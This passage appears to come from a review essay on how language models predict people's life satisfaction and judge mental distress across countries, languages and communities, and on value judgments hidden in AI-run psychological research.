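Older data from Mexico suggest how large this mistake can be. World Database of Happiness' *Study World Values Survey (2012)* gives the Mexican results from the survey's previous round, in which the average was 8.50 and 43.5% of people chose 10. Anyone who had guessed 7 for every Mexican, which is about the average for the 64 countries in the later round, would have been off by an average of 2.2 points. Someone who knew that Mexicans tend to choose high numbers could have guessed 9 for everyone and been off by 1.4, about a third less.

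Good predictions of individuals' life satisfaction always vary less than the scores people report, because no profile mentions last month's quarrel or a child's illness. But such surprises mostly cancel out across 1,000 people, so good predictions for Mexicans should average close to what Mexicans report. The narrow spread of the models' individual predictions is therefore partly unavoidable, but the models also understate the differences between countries, which is a real failure.

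Pataranutaporn and colleagues consider whether the survey is at fault, but note that the same national differences appear in repeated surveys. This rules out random noise, but not lasting national differences in how people answer, which would also appear every time. *Online and Survey Representations of Well-Being* (2026) warns that country rankings may combine real differences with the effects of translation, interpretation and response style.

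Latin America's advantage has some independent support. The Los Angeles Times' *What the World Happiness Report reveals about social media* (2026) quotes Jan-Emmanuel De Neve, an Oxford economist who co-edits the World Happiness Report, on the region's strong family and social ties. The profiles recorded marital status, the number of children and how important family was to the person, but not details such as how often the person shared meals with extended family, which may make up part of a country effect.

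Iraq is a weaker example than the others. Powdthavee later found that many Iraqis' satisfaction scores in the same survey round were nearly identical to their income scores, a pattern found in no other country. The models' predictions may therefore fit Iraqi answers poorly partly because the data are bad.

### Whether poor countries get worse predictions

The models' errors tended to be larger in countries with lower incomes, less internet access and more inequality. Pataranutaporn and colleagues attribute this to training text that comes mostly from rich places with good internet access. GPT and LLaMA were most accurate for the Netherlands and least accurate for Ethiopia, which fits that explanation.

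Gemma fits this pattern less well. It was most accurate on Iraq and least accurate on Mexico, which is far richer than Ethiopia. Gemma's predicted scores were too low nearly everywhere, so it would have looked accurate wherever people were dissatisfied. Poorer countries probably also have more people with very low scores, and regression predicted those people's scores poorly too. To attribute the models' errors in poor countries to their training text, a researcher would have to show that the models lose more accuracy there than a regression does.

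### Dragons, dinosaurs and similar wording

Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspected that a second cause was the models' reliance on similarity of wording. If "educated" often appears near "successful" and "happy" in text, a model might treat education as a cause of satisfaction. They tested this with facts too strange for any model to have learned about in training.

The experiment had four sets of seven statements. One set began with listening to unicorn voices daily and ended with having a dinosaur companion. The five statements in between moved gradually from one to the other, and included hearing whispers from fairy friends and keeping an ancient dragon as a pet. An OpenAI model wrote fake research papers claiming that the activity at one end raised life satisfaction and the activity at the other end lowered it. The papers did not mention the five statements in the middle. The team put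 these papers in the prompt, added one of the seven statements to a real person's profile, and asked for a prediction.

GPT and Gemma changed their predictions smoothly along the whole series, even though the fake papers covered only its two ends. LLaMA did the same less regularly. When the team swapped the claims, so that unicorn voices lowered satisfaction and dinosaurs raised it, the slope reversed. Fake papers on unrelated subjects produced no slope.

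Claude's predictions moved slightly in the expected direction, but the change was not statistically significant for any of the seven statements. Pataranutaporn and colleagues call this a more conservative way of generalizing. But the papers did cover two of the seven statements, and Claude's predictions barely changed even for those. Claude may have been cautious about extending a finding, or it may just have given little weight to research on dinosaur companions, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

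The other models also may not have done anything wrong. Someone who read several sound studies showing that dinosaur companions make people miserable would be sensible to worry about dragons. People often extend findings to similar cases, which is reasonable if the cases are similar in the way that matters. The experiment shows that models generalize from similarities in wording, but not that this caused the error about education. Claude was the exception in both tests, which suggests a possible link.

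"Happiness" and "life satisfaction" appear in similar sentences, but a model that treats them as interchangeable would be badly wrong about Egypt. In the Global Flourishing Study, Egypt ranked near the top on one and near the bottom on the other.

### One added sentence about Africa

Claude's predictions were especially inaccurate for sub-Saharan Africa. It expected people in Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe to be at least as satisfied as similar Americans, but they reported being much less satisfied. This bias may seem surprising, since a model trained on Western text could as easily have learned a picture of Africa as uniformly miserable.

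The team tried to correct this error by adding one sentence to the prompt, stating that "Sub-Saharan African countries tend to report lower average life satisfaction" than many other regions. They compared predictions with and without the sentence for people in 14 countries: those four, five in Latin America, and five others, including Japan and the United States.

The sentence partly worked. Claude's country effects for all four African countries fell significantly below that of the United States, and its errors for those countries shrank substantially, though a gap remained.

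Predictions for Latin America and the other countries changed too, although the sentence did not mention them. In the earlier version of the paper, Claude also seemed to weigh personal facts such as income and health differently once it had the sentence, even though the sentence was about a regional average. Anyone who used this method to correct predictions for one country would have to recheck all the others.

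The correction also depended on existing surveys from Ethiopia and Zimbabwe. For a country without surveys, the team could only have assumed that it resembled its neighbors, which would have replaced one careless generalization with another.

### Newer models

All four models in the study are now old, and none was a leading model when the paper appeared in November 2025. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku were small, inexpensive models. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retired Claude 3.5 Haiku on February 19, 2026, less than three months after the paper appeared, and requests to retired models fail.

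*Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026) repeated part of the exercise in September 2026 with 93,901 people from 66 countries and territories. The six models included GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Three ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, which may have worsened their performance.

The newer models' predictions still varied too little from person to person. Powdthavee found that, among people at the same income level, the standard deviation of life satisfaction scores was 24% lower in Gemini's predictions than in the human data, and 53% to 60% lower in those of the other five models. Ordinary regressions also narrowed the spread, as predictions about individuals generally do. But the models often got the share of people with very low or very high satisfaction wrong, which would matter to anyone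 using them to estimate how many people need help.

The models were better at predicting how much people's answers vary. Poorer people's answers vary more than richer people's, and all six models reproduced this. When Powdthavee removed income from the profiles, Claude's predictions still showed almost the same pattern, so it must have come from other details, perhaps people's jobs or whether they had gone without food.

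Newer models seem to have gone from giving income too little weight to giving it slightly too much, but it is too early to say that they have corrected the old mistake. People's satisfaction rose by 0.217 points for each step up a ten-step income scale, while the models' predictions rose by 0.239 to 0.284. Unlike the 2025 figures, these are not adjusted for other factors such as health and education. Richer people are usually healthier and better educated, so a model that exaggerated the importance of health and education could predict a steep rise in satisfaction with income while still giving income itself too little weight.

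Powdthavee did not publish an average error or compare national averages, so it is unclear whether current models still treat a Mexican like an American. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) offers weak evidence of improvement. It compared real and simulated national averages in the 27 countries of the European Union, and Claude's averages correlated with the real ones at 0.63 and 0.65 on two outcomes, neither of them life satisfaction. But a correlation can be high even when a model's national averages are too close together, as long as they are in roughly the right order. The European Union also contains none of the countries where the 2025 errors were worst.

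### Predicting an answer and choosing a standard

All of these studies check models against what people told an interviewer. Anyone with the survey data can test how well a model predicts those answers, but the data can't settle whether life satisfaction is the right measure of a good life. A philosopher who thinks that a good life consists of virtue or knowledge would have no reason to change her mind even if a model predicted every Mexican's and Ethiopian's answer without error.

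Some researchers explicitly separate people's survey answers from their feelings. *Human Wellbeing and Machine Learning*, a 2022 comparison of prediction methods on British, German and American surveys, tests which method best predicts people's answers and makes no claim about how those answers relate to their feelings. Pataranutaporn and colleagues go further by calling life satisfaction a core measure of human flourishing and holding that only people's own reports can reveal how they experience their lives. These are value judgments that the team brought to the data, though many people would agree with them.

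The same predictions might look better or worse against another measure of well-being. The Harvard Gazette's *The things that money can't buy* (2026), an interview with Tyler VanderWeele, lists Mexico among the top five countries for overall flourishing. VanderWeele says that richer countries tend to do better on people's evaluations of their lives but worse on relationships and meaning. A model that ranked countries by wealth would therefore do fairly well if graded on life evaluations but badly if graded on relationships or meaning.

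The University of Oxford's *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026) reports that Kerche, Zook and Graham asked ChatGPT to compare places directly, analyzed more than 20 million queries and found that the answers systematically favored wealthier, Western regions. According to Euronews (2026), the questions included where people are happier, and the model was GPT-4o mini, one of the four that had flattened the differences between countries. This result is compatible with the flattening, since a question that forces a choice can turn a tiny difference into a consistent preference. But "happier" could mean more cheerful, more satisfied or better off, and each gives a different ranking, so no one can call a particular answer wrong without first saying which meaning they are using.

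The models' extra weight on education can also be read in both ways. It is a mistake as a prediction of what people answer, but as a judgment about whose life is better, it matches a view that many parents and governments hold, including in countries far from the West. The 2025 prompt asked how satisfied "this person" is, not what number they gave, so a model might have shifted toward rating the life itself. Powdthavee's later prompt told models to answer as the person most likely would. A user who asks a chatbot whether a contented cousin with no schooling is doing well has given no such instruction, and no survey can show which answer is correct.

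## How models judge distress in different languages and communities

A researcher can check a model's estimate of someone's life satisfaction against the rating that person gave. Judgments of distress are harder to check because they depend on what counts as a symptom and how much of it is too much. Researchers need such a standard to judge whether a man who sleeps badly is depressed, or how worrying an angry post is. So far, those testing models on distress have mostly relied on clinical studies, translations of the same text and the opinions of the writer's own community.

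### Symptoms for six nationalities

In *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?*, Sakai, An and colleagues (2025) told models that they were people with depression and asked them to choose their symptoms. The personas were Western (American, Canadian and Australian) or Eastern (Japanese, Chinese and Indian). If the models had learned the pattern that clinical studies report, the Eastern personas would choose more bodily symptoms than the Western ones.

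The list of 14 symptoms came from a dataset based on the DSM-5. Five were bodily (fatigue, disturbed sleep, changes in weight or appetite, agitation and genitourinary symptoms), and the other nine, such as depressed mood and guilt, were psychological. The models had to choose one, three or five symptoms. One version of the prompt gave only a nationality, and a longer version also told the model to think about which symptoms people of its culture were likely to express. The combinations of five models, two prompts and three symptom counts made 30 settings in English.

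Sakai and colleagues scored each setting by subtraction:

alignment = *E* − *W*

Here *E* is the share of bodily symptoms among the Eastern personas' choices, and *W* is the same share for the Western personas. A score above 0 matches the clinical pattern. When GPT-4o had the longer prompt and chose a single symptom, it chose a bodily one 73% of the time as Eastern personas and 38% of the time as Western personas, so its score was 0.73 − 0.38 = 0.35.

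That was the best result. Only two of the other 29 settings scored above zero, at 0.08 for Meta's Llama and 0.04 for Alibaba's Qwen. The instruction to think about culture did not reliably help, and it lowered Qwen's score from 0.04 to −0.18.

Whatever the nationality, the models tended to choose the same few symptoms. In this selection from the list, 1 would mean that they chose a symptom at every opportunity:

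| Symptom | Prompts in English | Prompts in Japanese, Chinese or Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue or low energy | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Depressed mood | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Loss of interest | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Anger and irritability | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Disturbed sleep | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Worthlessness and guilt | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Suicidal ideas | 0.00 | 0.06 |

This ranking explains many of the scores near zero. A model that picks fatigue, depressed mood and loss of interest whenever it has three choices will have a bodily share of one-third for every nationality. The three-choice shares for GPT-4o, Qwen and Google's Gemma were all between 0.32 and 0.34.

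Fatigue, low mood and loss of interest are also the symptoms that the ICD-10 lists as most typical of depression. The models may only have learned what textbooks say, although a universalist could argue that they gave the right answer for everyone. Poor sleep is among the most common complaints when people around the world describe depression in their own words, yet the models chose it at only 15% of opportunities in English. They almost never chose suicidal thoughts, perhaps because safety training makes them less likely to raise the subject.

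The list limited what the models could show. It omits headaches and dizziness, though most of Kleinman's depressed patients in Changsha complained of both, and it omits "thinking too much" and a sinking heart. Even a model that could accurately reproduce how people in Zimbabwe describe despair could not have done so using this list. Sakai and colleagues acknowledge that the DSM-5 may miss how depression appears outside the West.

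The pattern they tested for is also cruder than the clinical evidence. A model that had learned Dere and colleagues' findings, such as the greater weight gain and oversleeping in Toronto, would have scored lower for reflecting them.

Sakai and colleagues also ran the prompts without any nationality, which is the closest thing to a direct test of whether the models assume a depressed person is Western unless told otherwise. They found the resulting choices "neither clearly Western-coded nor Eastern-coded". This is only weak evidence against such a default, because the Western and Eastern personas had chosen almost the same symptoms, so answers close to one set were bound to be close to the other. Four of the five models were also small, with seven or eight billion parameters, and all five are now old.

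Switching the Eastern personas' prompts to Japanese, Chinese or Hindi raised the score in half of the settings. The score rose in every setting for a small DeepSeek model and fell in every setting for GPT-4o. The average change was not statistically significant. The Western personas still answered in English, so the comparison mixed the effects of stated nationality and prompt language.

### The same text in English and Chinese

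Xu and Hu (2026), in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, changed only the language. They gave GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B several standard questionnaires about the stigma of mental illness, in English and in Chinese, without naming a country. Higher scores mean more stigma:

| What the questions cover (scale) | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, Chinese | Qwen3, English | Qwen3, Chinese |
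|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shame about seeking help (1–5) | 2.33 | 2.86 | 2.20 | 2.41 |
| Attitudes of health professionals (1–5) | 1.75 | 2.20 | 2.40 | 2.56 |
| What most people think of depression (1–6) | 2.21 | 2.73 | 3.00 | 3.14 |
| One's own view of depression (1–6) | 1.33 | 1.55 | 2.00 | 2.44 |
| What most people think of former patients (1–7) | 3.65 | 3.85 | 3.30 | 3.30 |

Xu and Hu also report effect sizes, which are the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. For shame about seeking help, the effect was large for GPT-4o, at 1.09, and 0.27 for Qwen3. For professional attitudes, the effects were 0.58 and 0.20. On a general scale of attitudes to mental illness, GPT-4o's effect was only 0.06, and the difference disappeared when they repeated the test with more random variation in the answers.

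These effect sizes are not comparable with those from surveys of people. Xu and Hu asked each question 100 times with a setting that keeps a model's answers nearly constant. The standard deviation therefore mostly reflects differences between questions, whereas in a survey it would reflect differences between people.

In one of two practical tasks, the models judged whether conversations about a fictional person with mental health difficulties contained anything stigmatizing. Recall, the share of stigmatizing conversations that a model caught, fell from 0.466 in English to 0.428 in Chinese for GPT-4o, and from 0.547 to 0.441 for Qwen3. False alarms did not change much. Even in English, GPT-4o missed more than half of the stigmatizing conversations.

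In the other task, the models rated the depression in social media posts as minimal, mild, moderate or severe. GPT-4o rated 43 posts too low in Chinese but not in English, and 11 too low in English but not in Chinese. For Qwen3, the figures were 46 and 17. The drop in Chinese was largest for moderate and severe posts, where an underestimate is most dangerous. Both models tended to rate minimal and mild posts too high in both languages, but the Chinese ratings were closer to the correct labels on average. Overall accuracy was below 45% in both languages.

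The researchers used English posts and conversations, which they had translated by machine and then checked. The experiment shows that a model can judge the same content differently in two languages, but it cannot show how well a model understands posts that Chinese speakers wrote themselves, since they might express distress differently.

Jia, Lam and Wang (2026), in *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, tested the effects of language and country separately. They gave ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 one short message from a friend who has no energy and finds it hard to concentrate. They presented it in English or Chinese and told the models to answer like someone who had grown up in either the United States or China. The models rated, from 0 to 100, how depressed the friend was and how likely they would be to recommend a therapist.

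Both models rated the depression higher in English than in Chinese, and both were more likely to recommend a therapist. ChatGPT's rating of the depression barely changed, from 66.7 in Chinese to 68.2 in English, but its likelihood of recommending a therapist rose from 72 to 81. DeepSeek's likelihood of recommending a therapist rose from 46 to 70, and its rating of the depression rose from 40 to 63. However, DeepSeek rated the depression at exactly 40 every time it answered in Chinese, which looks more like a quirk of that version than an assessment of the depression.

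The stated country had no such consistent effect. ChatGPT rated the friend as slightly more depressed in China than in the United States (68.6 versus 66.3), while DeepSeek, in English, rated the friend as slightly less depressed in China (62.4 versus 63.4). DeepSeek was also more willing to recommend a therapist in the American version. A user who writes in Chinese and says she lives in Chicago therefore gives a model two cues that may shift its judgment in different directions. These results come from one brief message, which is a narrow basis for a general rule, and Jia and colleagues doubt whether the smaller differences would matter in practice.

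Both studies suggest that models don't apply one Western standard to everybody. The standard changes with the language, as Lu, Song and Zhang also found for styles of thought. The models were more likely to see depression and suggest therapy in English, which fits the suspicion that English prompts bring in the norms of countries where therapy is common. But neither study asked people in China or the United States to judge the same texts, so it is unclear whose judgments the models' answers resembled. Many people in Lagos and Delhi also write to chatbots in English, and these experiments don't show which standard the models apply to them.

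Differences between languages can also arise because a model is less skilled in some of them. Al-Otaibi, Alotaibi and Alsalmi (2025), in *Communication Errors in Human–Chatbot Interactions*, counted 102 errors when ChatGPT-3.5 answered six Arabic requests for mental health support, and most were grammatical mistakes or repetitions. This explanation is less likely for Xu and Hu's results because English and Chinese are both well represented in training data.

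Comparisons of how well models detect depression in different languages can be unstable. In *Exploring biases related to the use of large language models*, Perez-Toro, Dineley and colleagues (2025) tested seven older models, including BERT and GPT-2, in three European languages. The models were given transcripts of patients in London, Barcelona and Amsterdam talking about something they were looking forward to, and had to identify those who scored above the usual threshold for depression on the PHQ-8 questionnaire. The researchers conclude that models generally did better in English. Yet in their simplest comparison, which balanced only the severity of depression, six of the seven did better in Spanish. Results were much better in English than in Spanish when the researchers also balanced age, but most models did better in Spanish when they balanced sex instead. Each test used only about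 31 transcripts, so a few correct guesses could change how the languages ranked. The study also used the PHQ-8 to define depression in all three languages, so it could not reveal a form of depression that the questionnaire misses.

### Whose distress, by whose standard

Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026), in *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, took their standard for judging distress from the communities in which people were writing. They gathered 1,198 posts from six Reddit forums for men, women, non-binary people, veterans, mothers and fathers. Then 321 raters made 9,587 judgments of whether a writer's distress was absent, mild, or at least moderate. Some raters belonged to the group in question and knew which forum the post came from, while others were outsiders and saw only the text.

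Insiders agreed with their community's combined judgment on whether a post showed distress 82.3% of the time, compared with 80.5% for outsiders. The researchers had chosen posts with strong emotional language, which outsiders can also recognize. The two groups differed more on a smaller set of posts drawn at random from the forums. Fathers saw distress in other fathers' posts more often than outsiders did. Outsiders thought 86% of the veterans' posts were asking for support, while veterans thought 63% were, but this gap narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

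The team compared the community judgments with those of nine versions of three open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and with three leading commercial models of 2025. These are the errors on the full set of posts, with the human outsiders for comparison:

| Judge | Rated distress too high | Rated distress too low |
|---|---|---|
| Human outsiders | 18% | 19% |
| Olmo 3 | 42% | 4% |
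| Ministral 3 | 33% | 7% |
| Qwen3 | 23% | 15% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 19% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 10% | 34% |

The open-weight models were least accurate on posts where a community saw little or no distress. They were right on only 31% to 44% of these, mostly because they rated the distress too high. Selecting emotional posts made the models look less accurate than they would be in ordinary use, and their accuracy in the random set was 54%. GPT-5 and Gemini also rated distress too high on such posts. Claude Opus 4 did not, but it more often underestimated distress.

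The models did respectably on another measure, a score from 0 to 1 that Aquilina and colleagues calculated by giving equal weight to each level of distress. A typical insider scored 0.57 against the rest of the community. Claude Opus 4 also scored 0.57, and Gemini and GPT-5 scored slightly above 0.6. But a model can agree with a community as often as its members do and still make errors mostly in one direction, which matters if the same model reads millions of posts.

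All the raters lived in the United States, spoke English and worked for an online research platform. Their disagreements show that even one WEIRD country has no single standard of distress for a model to adopt. They don't show how a model's standard compares with one in Dhaka or Changsha. The open-weight models found more distress than either insiders or outsiders did, though both groups were American. Eriksson and colleagues' results for everyday norms were similar. These findings complicate the idea of a Western default, because a model's standard can come from Western text without being the standard of any group of Western people.

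### When a reply explains distress by identity

A model can also misjudge distress by assuming a cause for it. Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CompAIssionate Other*, using social media posts about distress or suicidal thoughts. They added one sentence, such as "I'm an immigrant", "I'm White" or "I'm a student", to the start of an otherwise unchanged post. Six models replied to every version. Another model judged whether each reply blamed the writer's distress on the stated identity when the post had not. A researcher checked 50 of these judgments and agreed with 49.

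Adding a sentence about the writer's identity made little difference to whether a model recognized the risk of suicide or offered a crisis line, but it did change some explanations of the distress. In the larger of two collections of suicidal posts, Gemini 3.8 Flash attributed the distress to identity in 4.6% of its replies to people from marginalized groups, compared with 0.5% for majority groups. Immigrants received such explanations most often, in 14% of Gemini's replies to them in that collection and 34% in the other. When a post about worries over rent began "I'm White", the reply mentioned financial worries. When it began "I'm an immigrant", the reply mentioned immigration status instead.

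Rates varied a good deal between models, and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini hardly ever did this. Goel and colleagues call the pattern "compassionate othering", a term other researchers had used for medical students' sympathetic accounts of refugee patients. They accept that discrimination harms people's mental health and that a model's guess might sometimes be correct, but they object that the writer had not said so. The models also made little use of the immigrants' identity after bringing it up, since immigrants were among the least likely to be given the name of an organization that helps people like them.

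A prompt written with a clinician cut these attributions to below 1% of replies, but the replies then mentioned identity less overall, even where it might have helped. The study covered English posts and American categories, and each model replied only once. It still shows how a model tuned to take account of culture could go wrong.

### Accuracy or stereotype

Sakai and colleagues suggest that chatbots could emphasize bodily symptoms for users from Eastern countries and psychological ones for users from the West. This is risky because a model could treat a tendency as a rule, and their score would rate it higher for doing so. In Parker and colleagues' comparison of outpatients, 60% of Malaysian Chinese and 13% of Australians named a bodily symptom as their main complaint. Subtracting the second share from the first, as the score does, gives 0.47 for the real patients. A model that gave every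 Eastern persona a bodily symptom and every Western persona a psychological one would score 1, the highest possible, and would rank above a model that matched the real patients.

Evaluations should first check whether a model reproduces the size of a difference as well as its direction. A model should also allow for variation within each country. Two in five of those Malaysian Chinese patients did not name a bodily symptom, so a chatbot that steered them all toward headaches and fatigue would begin with symptoms that many of them had not named.

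National patterns also go out of date. Patients in Changsha appear to have mentioned low mood far more readily in 2002 than in 1980, so a model that learned the older studies well could describe a kind of patient who is now much less common. Sakai and colleagues raise a related worry that English text may teach models more about how Western writers portray Asian patients than about how those patients describe themselves.

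Group patterns are still useful if a clinician or a chatbot uses them to decide what else to ask. A doctor who knows that some patients mention their bodies first will ask a woman with headaches about her mood, and the question does no harm if her mood is fine. The pattern becomes a problem when it replaces what the person said, as it did when rent was changed to immigration status. Whether a model is adapting to someone or stereotyping her depends partly on timing. Before she has spoken, her nationality may be the only information the model has, but it should count for much less after she has described her troubles.

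Asking a model to adopt a community's perspective does not always make its ratings of distress more accurate. When Aquilina and colleagues told the open-weight models which community a post came from and asked them to adopt its perspective, the models overestimated distress less often in all six forums. However, they also underestimated it more often. In the women's forum, the share of posts they rated too low rose from 8% to 17%.

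### Whether a model should adopt local stigma

The models' higher stigma scores in Chinese may be accurate, in the sense that mental illness carries more shame in China than in the United States. Xu and Hu cite research that supports this, and they leave open whether such shifts are harmful, culturally meaningful or both. Jia and colleagues cite an experiment by Heller and colleagues in which Chinese–English bilinguals held more positive attitudes toward mental health issues when they read about them in English, so the models may be reproducing a pattern found in people.

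It matters whether a model is describing a view or expressing it as its own. Someone who asks what her colleagues will think if she takes sick leave for depression needs a truthful answer, even where that answer is discouraging. Xu and Hu's questionnaires allow a rough check, because some cover what "most people" think and others cover the respondent's own view. If the models were only describing Chinese society, only the answers about most people should have shifted. GPT-4o's answers about depression shifted on both, by 0.52 points for most people's view and 0.22 for its own. Qwen3's shifted more for its own view (0.44 points) than for most people's (0.14), and its answers about what most people think of former patients did not shift at all. At least for Qwen3, the shifts cannot be explained only by the model describing what other people think.

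Sensitivity to stigma would most naturally change a model's advice. A counselor who knows that a diagnosis could damage someone's marriage prospects might suggest a discreet clinic or a trusted relative. But stigma is no reason to rate the depression as milder, because people with severe depression need help wherever they live.

One could defend the lower ratings by arguing that severity also depends partly on culture. Both the DSM's exclusion for culturally approved responses and Wakefield's requirement of harm leave room for local standards, so a lower rating might be correct for a reaction that people expect in one place but find alarming in another. This argument is reasonable for mourning but much weaker as a defense of Xu and Hu's models. When only the language changed, those models reduced their ratings most for the moderate and severe posts, and they had no information about what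 the writers' communities expected.

Alexandrova's idea of imposition also applies here, because a patient can have good reason to reject the majority view in her own country. A model that replaces an American standard with the most common Chinese one may still impose a standard on the people whose distress it judges.

### Named concepts of distress and the missing test

None of these experiments tested whether a model understands a cultural concept of distress such as *kufungisisa* or *ataque de nervios*. The closest is *Lost without translation* (2025), for which researchers collected 247 phrases in 11 Indian languages for four states of mind, including depression and two forms of mania. They examined the phrases' embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent meaning. If a model had understood the phrases, those for depression would have formed one group and those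 for mania others.

The phrases formed no useful groups in their original languages, with a combined score of 0.002. Translating them first into either English or Chinese improved the results significantly. Because Chinese worked as well as English, the difficulty seems to come more from the models' knowledge of Indian languages than from a bias toward Western psychiatry. Two models made for Indian languages also did poorly. But the experiment did not ask a chatbot to interpret what anyone meant, and a model that cannot group phrases by their embeddings might still do better in conversation.

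Harmony, a project that matches similar questions from different questionnaires, ran an informal trial with kufungisisa, the Shona term for thinking too much. The tester put a general health questionnaire into Shona with Google Translate, and Harmony's software matched a question in it about being able to concentrate with one about thinking too much. The tester thought the match was roughly acceptable but wanted a Shona speaker to check it. Concentration is at best a small part of what people in Zimbabwe mean by kufungisisa.

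Other papers explain why such tests are needed but do not provide them. *Finetuning Large Language Models for Automated Depression Screening in Nigerian Pidgin English* (2026) warns that general models may overlook expressions such as "my head dey heavy", which can convey tiredness or low mood. *Cross-Lingual Mental Health Ontologies for Indian Languages* (2025) proposes mapping patients' own expressions to clinical terms, because the DSM-5 and the latest ICD lack some of the concepts patients express. Fouda and colleagues left culture out of their psychiatry benchmark.

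Researchers have begun to test people in this way. *U.S. Clinicians' Recognition and Diagnosis of Cultural Concepts of Distress* (2026) examined how American professionals diagnose such cases. Clinicians can find these cases difficult, as *The humanitarian AI paradox* acknowledges, but they can ask follow-up questions and draw on a relationship with the patient. No published study appears to have given leading chatbots descriptions of several named concepts and compared the chatbots' judgments with those of people who use the terms.

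Such a test would need different kinds of cases. One Puerto Rican woman might have an ataque at her brother's funeral and feel better the next day, while another might have one after months of low mood and heavy drinking. A model would fail the test if it called both cases panic disorder or called both a cultural custom.

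## How one culture's concept becomes a universal finding in AI-run research

When researchers use a language model to score thousands of interviews, its misjudgments of people's distress become part of a published finding. A woman talking to the same model as a chatbot can correct it by telling it more, but the people whose interviews it misjudges may never find out.

AI systems can already carry out nearly every stage of a psychological study. *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that formed hypotheses, ran an online experiment with 288 people, analyzed the results and wrote three papers on memory and mental imagery. Each project took about 17 hours and cost about $114 to run, not counting roughly $4,500 in payments to participants. The researchers had given the system established tests, so it did not have to invent its own measures. The paper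 *auto-psych* (2026) presents another system, which designs experiments, launches them online and analyzes the data. Its test case was why some sequences of coin flips look more random than others.

An AI system that studies well-being or mental disorder has to assume something about what makes a life go well, and it may do so at several points in the same study.

### From a question to a recommendation

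Suppose Madagascar's health ministry asks an AI research system whether moving to the city harms people's mental health. This study is invented, but researchers did encounter the translation problem in the table when they adapted a depression questionnaire in the country's southwest.

| Step | Value judgment | Likely wording in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the construct | Poor mental health means depression as the DSM defines it | "Mental health" in the title, "depression" in the methods |
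| Translating the scale | Which meaning of a local phrase (lazy, bored, tired, unmotivated) counts as a symptom | "A Malagasy version of the PHQ-8" |
| Cleaning the data | Whether a widow's grief is an illness | A line about exclusions, or nothing |
| Labelling interviews | How much worry, anger or restraint is too much | "A language model scored the transcripts" |
| Simulating extra respondents | Whose answers can stand in for those of people nobody interviewed | A larger sample size |
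| Summarizing earlier studies | Which studies are about the same thing | "Previous research links city life to poor mental health" |
| Recommending a policy | Whose suffering deserves money first | "Expand screening for depression" |

Even if every phrase in the right-hand column is accurate, a reader could finish the report without learning that anyone had made a judgment. Later summaries drop more detail. The methods section might name the questionnaire, while the abstract mentions only depression and the press release says that city life is bad for mental health.

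The wording of a request may strongly affect what an AI agent chooses to study. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) had a coding agent devise its own research questions. Over 13 trial runs, Fujimura reworded the short passage specifying the agent's research area, and the agent's topics shifted considerably as the wording changed. A tool's builders can also narrow the choice in advance. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026) describes a research agent calibrated for publication in 22 journals, including the *American Sociological Review* and the *American Political Science Review*. Such an agent would probably favor measures that those journals' reviewers already know, although the paper does not test this.

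### How research agents choose measures

The most detailed evidence on how AI agents choose measures comes from finance. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 agents, running on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6, the same ten years of stock market data and six hypotheses to test. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents chose one family of statistics, and all the Opus agents chose another. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars typically found that it rose by 6.1% a year, while those that measured it in shares typically found that it fell by 4.6% a year.

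A researcher who picks a model may therefore also be picking a measure without knowing it. On some choices, the agents all did the same thing. For example, all 150 fitted a trend line to the data, whereas 58% of the human teams in an earlier study of similar questions calculated relative changes, a method no agent used. The agents' instructions may have encouraged this choice. Gao and Xiao warn that if AI analysts all chose the same option, an "invisible sensitivity" to whatever the models had in common would replace visible disagreement.

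No published study appears to have given AI agents a survey with several measures of well-being and recorded which ones they choose. The choice would matter because a country such as Sweden can rank high on one measure and low on another.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, asked AI agents to use a survey of American teenagers to test whether social media affects adolescents' mental health. Some agents received a paragraph expressing belief in the effect, and others received a skeptical one. Each agent tried 100 statistical models and reported one. Agents that received the paragraph expressing belief reported larger effects. Across this and three other questions, another AI model checked 160 analyses for major errors and passed 86%. Human experts checked 40 of these, and a majority of reviewers passed 31. The reviewers saw about as much detail as a typical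 article provides, which did not include the other 99 models each agent had tried.

Beliefs had less influence in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026). Telling agents that a hypothesis was plausible or implausible changed their conclusions only modestly, while telling them to look for support changed them a lot. In both experiments, though, the researchers planted opposing views and could see the effect by comparing the groups. If every agent shared the same cultural default, there would be no opposing group to show its effect.

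Some of these choices are also so small that nobody would think to list them. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that about a third of the 1,120 decisions recovered from the agents in that second experiment did not fit the researchers' list of analytic choices, and that one of these changed a conclusion. In a study of depression, such a decision could be whether to exclude people bereaved in the past two months.

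### Six models score video diaries

In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026) used language models to rate psychopathology from video diaries. Each day for about two weeks, 108 English-speaking adults recorded a video of about a minute on the most significant event of their day. Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, read the transcripts and rated five kinds of psychopathology from 0 to 100, among them negative emotion, detachment from others and "anankastia", or excessive self-constraint. The prompt named the trait, listed its signs and told the model to use the context. The ratings were zero-shot, meaning that the researchers did not first train the models on diaries that experts had scored. The researchers averaged the six models' scores.

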